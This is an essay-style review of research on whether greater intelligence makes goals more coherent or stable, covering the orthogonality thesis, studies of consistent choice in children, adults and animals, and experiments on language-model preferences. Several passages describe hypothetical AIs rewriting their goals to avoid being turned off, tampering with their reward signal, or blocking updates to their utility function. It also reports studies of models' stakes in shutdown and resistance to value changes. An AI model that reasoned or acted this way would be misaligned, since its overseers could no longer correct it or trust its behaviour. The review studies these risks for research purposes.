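He then extends this coherence to other agents in three steps:

1. To carry out long plans, the AI must coordinate with its future selves.
2. Software can be copied and divided, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that inherit its goals.
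3. The AI inherited its own goals from its designers, who inherited theirs from other people, so it should try to make its goals cohere with everyone's.

A paperclip AI that reasoned like this would ask why people wanted paperclips and make useful ones. Petersen estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many clips as possible of one alloy, shape and size.

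The third step is the weakest. A woman may know exactly why her parents sent her to law school and still not want to be a lawyer. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. But Petersen's starting point is plausible. If an agent begins with a vague goal, learning more will force it to decide what it wants, and its decision may surprise whoever gave it the goal.

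In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to arguments of this kind that moral understanding needn't bring moral motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without wanting to follow them. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. Dung answers that this concerns a system's ability to reason about morality, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns what the system wants.

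A stronger argument combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but concedes that most of his argument for stable goals fails if it is true. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who specialise in these questions accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

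Dung argues that even this link wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, because it only determines what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then killed people without hesitation, philosophers who accept the link would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, not that such a machine was impossible. Dung leaves open whether developers can train a system to solve a wide range of real problems without limiting which goals it could have.

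If moral insight did change a superintelligence's goals, the change would probably redirect its efforts without reducing them. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers that pleasure is the only good. It would have a reason to convert as much matter as possible, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Changing goals for strategic reasons

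An agent that judges its options by its present goals may still have a reason to give those goals up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip AI and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip AI refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. The captor promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip AI obeys because doing so results in more paperclips.

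Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that bargains like this could be common. In their opening story, an AI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. They wouldn't believe a promise to look after them, because the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. So the AI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

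An agent usually has a strategic reason to change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would therefore have no such reason, while one with a few powerful rivals would change its goals somewhat. Among many equals competing to survive, an AI might give up almost all of its original goal for whatever goals best influenced the others, and the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goals.

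Miller and colleagues regard these cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal in every environment. The cases don't affect the weak version, the claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

A series of sensible bargains can also end badly for the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With some invented numbers:

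| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original paperclip goal | Value by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| War with the third AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Surrender to the third AI | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because 150 is more than 100, and later surrenders because 200 is more than 50. Each choice was an improvement by the goal it had at the time, yet it now works to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have agreed to the alliance only if it also made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser might then trust it less. The paperclip AI works as hard as ever for whichever goal it has, so these bargains reduce only how long it keeps each one.

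*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats an incentive to change one's own goal as something designers may want to remove. Its test assumes that an agent could never achieve its present goal better by changing that goal than by keeping it. If this assumption changes which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it. The captured paperclip AI has this incentive, because it would have no reason to obey without the promised heap. The paper also defines goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve them, even by building other agents that would resist change. This requirement would rule out Omohundro's robot, which avoids rewriting itself by building an improved second machine. If developers can give capable agents such goals, goal preservation is not an inevitable result of intelligence.

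### Taking control of the reward signal

Developers train many AI systems with a reward signal, a number that rises when the system does what they want. They might reward a cleaning robot when its camera shows a clean floor. A clever enough robot could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera, or change the number directly. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this possibility by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations.

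Miller and colleagues argue that the robot's goal hasn't changed, even though it may seem to have lost interest in cleaning. A robot that wanted clean floors would see no use for the photograph, because the photograph does nothing to clean them. A robot that uses the photograph wanted a high number all along, and cleaned only to get it. Both goals led to the same behaviour until the robot became capable enough to reach the camera, so its designers had no easy way to tell them apart before then.

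An agent that gains control of its reward signal usually stays goal-directed but directs its effort elsewhere. A robot that wants its reward reading to stay high needs electricity, working memory and some way to prevent people from resetting it, so it may acquire many new instrumental goals. It would stop being goal-directed only if it cared about nothing beyond the current reading, because it would then have nothing left to do once the reading reached its maximum.

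*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of a model of the world that it learns from its observations and actions. A robot with such a goal could work out that its own tape had made the camera show a clean floor while the real floor was still dirty. But the agent's model will contain errors, and its utility function will need updating as the model improves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that the agent might calculate that blocking those updates would better serve its current utility function, and so protect a mistaken version of the goal its designers intended.

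### When a better model has no place for the goal

Learning more about the world can also leave a goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an agent's model of what exists). He imagines an AI that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so it must work out what its goal now means before it can plan.

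De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searches for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible.

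The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the corresponding end of the old one, and matched the new middle square with the two old middle squares, with a probability of about ½ each. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, so the agent should still walk to the right-hand end.

The same translation would have made a different goal less precise. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle square about ½. The agent would still have a goal, but it would now partly value a place it hadn't known existed.

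De Blanc acknowledges that his method is improvised and takes too much computation for large models. Goals defined in terms of what an agent perceives would still apply after its model changes, but he rejects this approach because the agent might then manipulate its reward signal.

This kind of goal change comes closest to the Buddhist claim that desire fades when people see that there is no lasting self. An agent would stop being goal-directed if it had only one goal and nothing in its new model corresponded to that goal. A priest who wants only to please the sun god has nothing left to aim for once he believes that the sun is a ball of gas. If he also wants good harvests, he still has a goal and may pursue it through irrigation. De Blanc points out that the old and new models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other, which probably makes complete loss of goals rare. An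 agent that learns more about the world will usually keep a revised version of its goal.

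## Studies of people and animals: ability, consistency and motivation

Economists, psychologists and biologists have tested people and animals of differing ability. Most of their studies measure consistency, and a few measure persistence or strength of motivation. None can measure how many things a person or animal wants, because the experimenters choose what to offer.

### How to test whether choices fit together

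Nobody can observe a utility function directly, so economists look at what people choose when prices change. Suppose Nadia has €10 to spend on fruit on Saturday and another €10 on Sunday.

| Basket | Saturday (apples €1, pears €2) | Sunday (apples €2, pears €1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pear basket: 2 apples, 4 pears | €10, and she buys it | €8 |
| Apple basket: 4 apples, 2 pears | €8 | €10, and she buys it |

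On Saturday, Nadia could have bought the apple basket and had €2 left for more fruit. If she always likes having more fruit, she must prefer the pear basket to the apple basket. Her choice on Sunday implies the opposite. Unless her tastes changed overnight, no utility function fits both choices.

Nadia's choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. People reveal a preference for X over Y if they choose X when they could have afforded Y, or if a chain of such choices links the two, such as X over W and W over Y. Under GARP, someone who has revealed a preference for X over Y never chooses Y when X would have cost less. The economist Sidney Afriat proved that a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when they all maximise a single utility function that increases with the amount of every good, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*.

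An efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. To calculate it, economists count X as preferred to Y only if Y would have cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e that leaves no violations. Each basket Nadia turned down would have cost 80% of her budget, so her index is 0.8, and she wasted up to a fifth of her money. Andrews points out that the index can be 1 even when someone has broken GARP, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Some economists therefore prefer to calculate how much money a trader could extract from the person.

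The test can't always distinguish a cycle in someone's preferences from a gap in them. Nadia had to buy one of the two baskets each day even if she couldn't rank them, so her choices might look contradictory even though her preferences weren't.

### Children, students and households

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave this kind of test to 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 economics undergraduates in Oregon. Each participant saw eleven lists of snack combinations, such as two bags of crisps and three boxes of juice, and circled a favourite on each. The researchers then picked one list at random and handed over the snacks the participant had circled on it. This gave everyone a reason to answer honestly and left little time for tastes to change.

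| Group | Choices that broke GARP, out of 11 | Participants with no violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Children became much more consistent between the ages of seven and eleven. The undergraduates were hardly more consistent than the eleven-year-olds, although they were a more select group in mathematical ability and general intelligence. A harder test might have shown a difference between the two groups. Among 37 sixth graders whose scores on a state mathematics test were available, those with higher scores broke GARP slightly less often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

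The researchers had planned to compare the children with graduate students and faculty in economics. But most of these experts chose only crisps or only juice because they knew this would satisfy GARP. They said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each participant divided points between two accounts on 25 different budgets, knowing that each account had an equal chance of being the only one to pay out. Their average efficiency index was 0.88. Participants with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and those with little education scored 2.6 points lower than the highly educated. An index one standard deviation higher was associated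 with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and occupations.

The index was only weakly correlated with cognitive ability. A subset of 467 participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The correlation between puzzle scores and the index was 0.19, so differences in one accounted for less than 4% of the differences in the other.

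A consistent person can still choose badly. Someone who put every point into the same account would get a perfect consistency score of 1, even though that account was often more expensive and no more likely to pay out. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money, but it lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.73.

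### Intelligence and persistence among truck drivers

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) provide stronger evidence on intelligence in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, a study of 1,066 trainee drivers at an American trucking company. The trainees took a nonverbal IQ test that involved completing patterns. They then chose between a lottery and a fixed payment that rose from one question to the next, and between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. A consistent driver should switch options at most once as the payment changes, because anyone who prefers $5 to a lottery should also prefer $6 to it.

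Drivers in the top quarter on the IQ test were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to choose consistently between lotteries and fixed payments, and about 15% more likely to choose consistently between earlier and later payments. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for schooling, age, race, household income and personality. These adjustments make some other explanations less likely, but they can't prove that intelligence caused the consistency.

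The study also provides evidence on persistence. Most of the trainees had borrowed the cost of their training from the company, which would cancel the debt if they stayed for a year. More than half left before then. Drivers in the top quarter on the IQ test were about twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to stay for six months.

The drivers also played a game against a computer in which the players took turns adding one to three points to a total, and whoever reached 15 won. To win, a player has to reason backwards from 15. Drivers who did well stayed in the job longer, and taking their scores into account weakened the link between IQ and staying. Burks and colleagues suggest that good planners did the job better and had also predicted more accurately, before signing up, whether they could tolerate the long hours and weeks away from home. If so, the more able drivers may have persisted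 because they chose a goal that suited them, rather than because they were more committed to whatever goal they had.

Staying in a job is also different from being ambitious. A very ambitious driver might leave after three months to start a trucking company. A driver who quits may also give up the instrumental goal of driving for this employer but keep the final goal of a comfortable life.

### When mistakes look like preferences

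Burks and colleagues also found that drivers with higher IQs were more patient and more willing to take gambles that were favourable on average. They believed that intelligence affects preferences as well as errors, because if it only reduced errors, low-scoring drivers' answers would vary more but wouldn't lean in any particular direction.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues showed in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* that random errors can skew answers in one direction, depending on the questions. They asked Danish adults to choose ten times between a safer lottery and a riskier one that improved each time. To explain the problem, they imagine two women, Ann and Beth, who feel the same way about risk, but Ann never makes mistakes and Beth sometimes answers at random. Suppose both are slightly cautious and prefer the safer lottery in three choices on one list of ten and six on another,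 and a fifth of Beth's answers are random. On average, half of those random answers will be safe, whatever she prefers.

| | Ann's safe choices | Beth's average | How Beth appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with three ideal safe choices | 3 | 3.4 | More cautious than Ann |
| List with six ideal safe choices | 6 | 5.8 | Less cautious than Ann |

The Danish results fit this explanation. Participants with higher cognitive ability made fewer safe choices on a list like the first (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people) and more on a list like the second (0.11 among 1,142 people). More intelligent people can't be both more and less cautious than others. When Andersson and colleagues allowed error rates to vary with ability, they found no relationship between ability and attitudes to risk, but a strong one between ability and errors.

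The finding that intelligent drivers are more patient could have a similar problem. Someone who prefers to wait for the larger payment in every question can only make mistakes that look like impatience. But this objection supports the link between intelligence and consistency. It suggests that intelligence may help people act on their preferences more reliably without changing those preferences.

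*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) describes an experiment in Singapore that comes closer to showing cause and effect. One group did 60–90 minutes of demanding mental work while another watched relaxing videos. Fatigue made people's attitudes to uncertain gains and losses less stable. This suggests that consistent choice uses mental capacity, but being tired is different from being less intelligent, and tired people may care less about answering carefully.

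### Does consistency rise with intelligence across species?

Rats and pigeons respond to prices much as shoppers do. In experiments that the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and the psychologist Leonard Green summarised in 1995, animals pressed levers for food. The limit on presses was their income, and the amount of food per press set the price. After about two weeks, the experimenters gave less of one food per press but allowed enough presses for the animal to keep its old diet. An animal with consistent preferences should not then eat more of that food, because it could have chosen any such diet before the change and had presses left over. According to Harbaugh and colleagues, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons ate less of it. They add that this test is much less demanding than those given to humans.

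Honeybees sometimes have cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Shafir offered 15 bees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of sugar water. Three of the bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. One explanation is that a bee compares depth and sugar water separately instead of giving each flower an overall score. For example, it might choose the shallower flower unless the deeper one contains far more sugar water. The academic who prized rank only when the difference in pay was small had cyclic preferences for the same reason.

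Cleverer animals can show similar cycles. Bateson (2002) reports them in grey jays, which belong to the crow family, known for its reputed intelligence. Rufous hummingbirds change their preferences when the available options change. Given two flowers, they preferred the one with the more predictable amount of nectar, but given three, they preferred the one with intermediate variation.

These results don't show a steady rise in consistency from bees to birds to people, but the tests are too different to rule one out. Even among students, 9% broke GARP in an experiment on sharing money and 57% did in one with eight different goods to choose from. Only 20% of the bees had circular preferences, but that doesn't make them more rational than the students. A fair comparison would need to give every species the same kind of choice, with rewards it cared about equally, and there is no obvious way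 to do that for bees and people.

Consistency also may not rise steadily with intelligence. An animal that always takes the largest piece of food will never choose in a circle, even if it has little intelligence. An animal that also considers distance, danger and taste can contradict itself in more ways, and Bateson (2010) notes that choices are harder when the options differ in several respects. People can also be consistent by choosing in a simple way, like the economists who chose only juice.

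Evolution might not favour consistency in every situation. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) describes a mathematical model in which an animal whose options may change sometimes does best by choosing in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). The value of eating a cherry now can depend on which other fruit is likely to be there later, so choices that seem contradictory may turn out to be consistent once an observer considers the future. Natural selection would not eliminate such a cycle, because the animal would lose nothing by it.

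### Intelligence, wisdom and meditation

The philosophers who thought that the wise want less were using "wise" in an older sense, which includes judging which things are worth wanting. An IQ test measures how well someone solves problems set by someone else, such as completing patterns. A driver could complete every pattern correctly and still spend his wages on things he knows will make him miserable.

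Wiser people may not be more consistent. Many cultures associate wisdom with old age, but in the Dutch study the older participants' efficiency index was 5.1 percentage points lower than the younger ones'. This is weak evidence, since older people aren't always wiser and some participants may have found it harder to do the task on a computer.

Meditation is a more direct, though still imperfect, way to test the claim that insight weakens desire. In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018) had some participants do a short mindfulness exercise and others do something else, then asked how motivated they were to do a task. In four experiments, the meditators reported less motivation. They thought less about the future and felt calmer, which seemed to explain the effect. But in the last four of the five experiments, they did the task about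 as well as the other participants.

The meditators reported less motivation but did not perform worse, so this does not clearly show that meditation makes people pursue goals less hard. According to the University of Minnesota, Hafenbrack thinks the exercise also gave people a break from their worries, which improved their concentration enough to make up for their lower motivation. If he is right, an observer who looked only at their results would have missed the drop in motivation, while one who relied only on their reports would have expected them to do worse.

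Later work gives the finding limited support. In a follow-up study, Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022) found that a brief mindfulness exercise had no effect on controlled motivation, the kind that comes from pressure or reward. Since they measured a specific kind of motivation, their result doesn't directly contradict the original one, but it makes a general loss of drive less likely.

It may also matter whose goal it is. Carleton University's *Mindfully Motivated* reports that Aidan Smyth and Marina Milyavskaya found preliminary evidence that ten minutes of meditation can maintain or even increase people's motivation to pursue their own goals, but no such benefit for an arbitrary laboratory task. Payutto's two sweepers differ in a similar way, since wisdom should weaken Harry's wish for sweets but leave Sarah's wish for a clean house unchanged.

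None of these experiments tests the Buddhist claim, because the tradition holds that the understanding that ends craving takes many years to develop. A student who has focused on her breath for fifteen minutes may be calmer, but she has probably not changed her mind about what is worth wanting.

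## Experiments on AI preferences across levels of capability

Researchers can give weak and strong AI models exactly the same test, which they can't do with bees and students. Most of the experiments measure how consistent a model's preferences are. Some also measure how decisively a model prefers one thing to another, and one observed what models did with free time.

### How forced choice works

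Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked mainly about the ones whose answers were hardest to predict.

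They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, their method assigns each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wobble around the average. The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

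Suppose a model's average utilities are 2 for a horse, 1 for a kayak and 0 for $10, each with a variance of ½. The formula predicts that it will pick the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak over the $10 84% of the time, and the horse over the $10 98% of the time. If the first two predictions hold but the model picks the $10 over the horse 84% of the time, its preferences form a cycle and no set of utilities can fit them. The best fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. The researchers therefore measure how consistent a model is by fitting utilities to some of its choices and checking how well those utilities predict the rest.

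### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and measured capability by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and utilities fitted to their choices predicted those choices better.

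More capable models' preferences were also more consistent in other ways. They valued lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, at closer to the average utility of the prizes. Another test used 20 invented scenarios in which one starting situation was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. For example, working hard made promotion more likely. More capable models' utilities for the starting situations were closer to the values implied by the outcomes' utilities and probabilities. The fit became much worse when the researchers reversed the probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely. This is some evidence that more capable models value steps for what they lead to, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

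More capable models did not value power more, though the theory might also suggest that they would. The researchers rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and compared this with how much the models liked that outcome. The link was moderate and did not grow with capability. For power gained by force, it weakened as capability increased.

In one test of persistence, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to reversals of preferences they held strongly. The researchers add that this doesn't show that today's models actively resist having their values changed.

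Larger models are more decisive, but this doesn't prove that their preferences are complete, because a model that has to reply "A" or "B" can't leave two options unranked. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was labelled A. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and their utilities fitted better when they counted such pairs as 50–50. But it could also reflect a gap in the model's preferences, like the student's between law and music. An offer of $3,100 could have tested this, as the small scholarship did for her.

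### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because a model's choices between hypothetical outcomes, such as being given a car, have no consequences. In one experiment, a model saw two questions and answered the one it preferred. Most of the questions came from the website Quora and asked for things like relationship advice or troubleshooting help. In another experiment, the model chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a collection covering 44 occupations, and started on the one it chose. To save money, the researchers stopped it after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model wasn't told this before it chose.

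More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of question (r = −0.67) and stronger preferences between questions (r = 0.51). They also had stronger preferences between pieces of work (r = 0.55). Strength here is how far the fitted probability of choosing one option is from 50%, averaged over all pairs, so a model that would pick one of two questions 90% of the time scores 0.4 for that pair. This measures how decisively a model chooses. If a model always picks the question about chemistry, that doesn't show it will work harder on it.

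Part of the fall in cycles may have come from position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first (or second). Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always picked the first option on the work tasks, favouring it by 257 to 1.

When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles in choices of question weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14. The rank correlation was −0.43, and one at least that strong would appear about one time in eight if there were no real link. For the work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 among 13 models, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

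Wang and colleagues think the unfiltered results are more representative, because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the reason. That argument is fair if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model. But the unfiltered results are less convincing as evidence that more capable models have more coherent preferences, because the descriptions of the work tasks were long and the weaker models may have handled long texts badly.

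### Tedious work and free time

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoid tedious work. Three of their tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, alphabetizing words and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. A model could choose a shorter list or one twice as long, such as 20 temperatures or 40, and then had to complete the list it chose.

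A model that simply disliked long answers would choose the shorter list for both tedious and creative tasks. The researchers therefore measured how much more often a model chose the shorter list for tedious tasks than for creative ones, after allowing for the length of the answers. If a model picked the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

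The gap grew with capability. The correlation between the two was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason (write out their working before they answer) and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the lower figure could be due to chance. The more capable reasoning models chose tedious work less often and creative work more often.

Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain this, since developers want models that will do tedious work for their customers. If they are right, the result favours the causal claim over the training claim. But they had no access to the models from before they were trained as assistants, so they couldn't check where the aversion came from. A capable model might also choose the shorter list simply because it is more likely to get everything right. Converting 160 temperatures without showing any working gives it 160 chances to make a mistake,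 while a joke about an acronym can't be incorrect.

To see what models do without a task, the researchers asked each of the 20 models to write 20 pieces on any subject. Another AI model described 84% of the pieces as contemplative. Memory and attention were the most common subjects, and others included silence, stillness and aimlessness. The researchers then wrote questions that would prompt similar pieces, such as one asking what is so special about fungi, and mixed them with the ordinary Quora questions. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to any other category.

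This sounds a little like the superintelligence at rest that Alberto Romero imagined. However, when the researchers told the models that they had free time and gave them a computer terminal and web access, the more capable ones took more turns (r = 0.66), used their tools more (r = 0.65) and covered more topics in a session (r = 0.56). All the models could stop whenever they liked, up to a limit of ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

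Of the measures in these experiments, the number of topics comes closest to counting a model's wants, but it partly measures skill. Some of the weaker models got confused by the tools and gave up early, and a more skilful model can do more in ten turns. Still, nothing in the sessions suggests that more capable models want to do less when nobody is asking them for anything.

### Improving one outcome step by step

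Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit to a fixed set of choices shows much. They argue that if a model really prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A gets better. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, asking each question ten times in each order.

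For example, a ladder might describe a bicycle that the model receives, and the fixed statement might be that a famous athlete sets a world record. Ajayi and colleagues use the first model's percentages to illustrate a pass. The second model's percentages differ only at step 5.

| Step | Bicycle | First model picks the bicycle | Second model picks the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has a cracked frame and can't be ridden | 10% | 10% |
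| 2 | Can be ridden, but the brakes often fail | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | Is safe, but the gears slip | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | Works normally | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Works normally and is comfortable | 65% | 45% |
| 6 | Is also light and fast | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | Is also built to fit its owner perfectly | 90% | 90% |

The first model passes because its percentage never falls. The second fails because it picked the ordinary bicycle 10 times out of 20 but the comfortable one only 9 times. Pairing 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements gives 3,000 sets of seven percentages for each model. A model's strict monotonicity is the share of these sets in which the percentage never falls.

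Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off and on:

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (small) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (middle) | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (large) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model was the most consistent both with and without reasoning, and the small model with reasoning did better than the large one without it. Size didn't predict the results well across companies either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the large GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%. Reasoning didn't always help; it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

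When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. The mistakes appeared when they compared each step with something else, though most of their percentages still rose overall, with small dips along the way.

Some of the dips may be sensible reactions to badly written steps. Ajayi and colleagues began with 146 ladders and used another model, GPT-5.5, to remove the bad ones. For instance, they rejected a ladder if GPT-5.5 couldn't put its seven steps in the right order. They also asked it whether each step changed only the intended feature. The answer was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 ladders, but they didn't reject a ladder for that reason.

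A model also passes strict monotonicity if its percentage never changes. For example, a model that would rather save a species from extinction than have any bicycle will pick the bicycle 0% of the time at every step and pass. Its preference is consistent, but the ladder has hardly tested it. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and unusually flat results, with a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of cases when it reasoned. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest scores but a reliable upward trend in 86% of cases.

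This makes the benefit of reasoning harder to judge. Six models were tested with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of them. But reasoning also reduced the share of reliable upward trends in all six, so some of the improvement may come from flatter results. Nano's improvement is probably at least partly real, because the model also picked the better of two steps on the same ladder more often with reasoning (98.5%, up from 95.8%).

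### Investments, points and budgets

Economists have tested models on other rules of consistent choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All 12 preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences were transitive in 86% to 100% of the triples of investments that could test this.

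The models did much worse when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly inferior to the other two. Nobody should want it, so adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original investments over the other. On a scale where 1 means the odds didn't change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A model would score 0.92 if its odds changed by about 17%, and 0.12 if they changed by a factor of about 15.

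On this test, the smaller versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o each scored higher than the larger versions. The scoring method may partly explain this. The larger Llama and Qwen models had more decisive preferences, so the same slight change in how they valued an investment would have moved their odds further, which could have made them appear less consistent.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid a threat. They told eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to score as many points as possible, with each choice worth its own number of points. But choosing 3 would also lead to a threatened outcome, such as being shut down or deleted, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that cared about both points and survival should choose 3 when the threat is mild and switch to a lower number once it is severe enough. In another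 version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

That rarely happened. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off. According to the abstract, only five (10.4%) were meaningfully coherent, though the introduction gives 8.3%. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences. But a model that always chose 3 would show no trade-off and still be consistent, because it would be following its instructions exactly. That would suggest the model cared little about being shut down, or didn't believe the threat.

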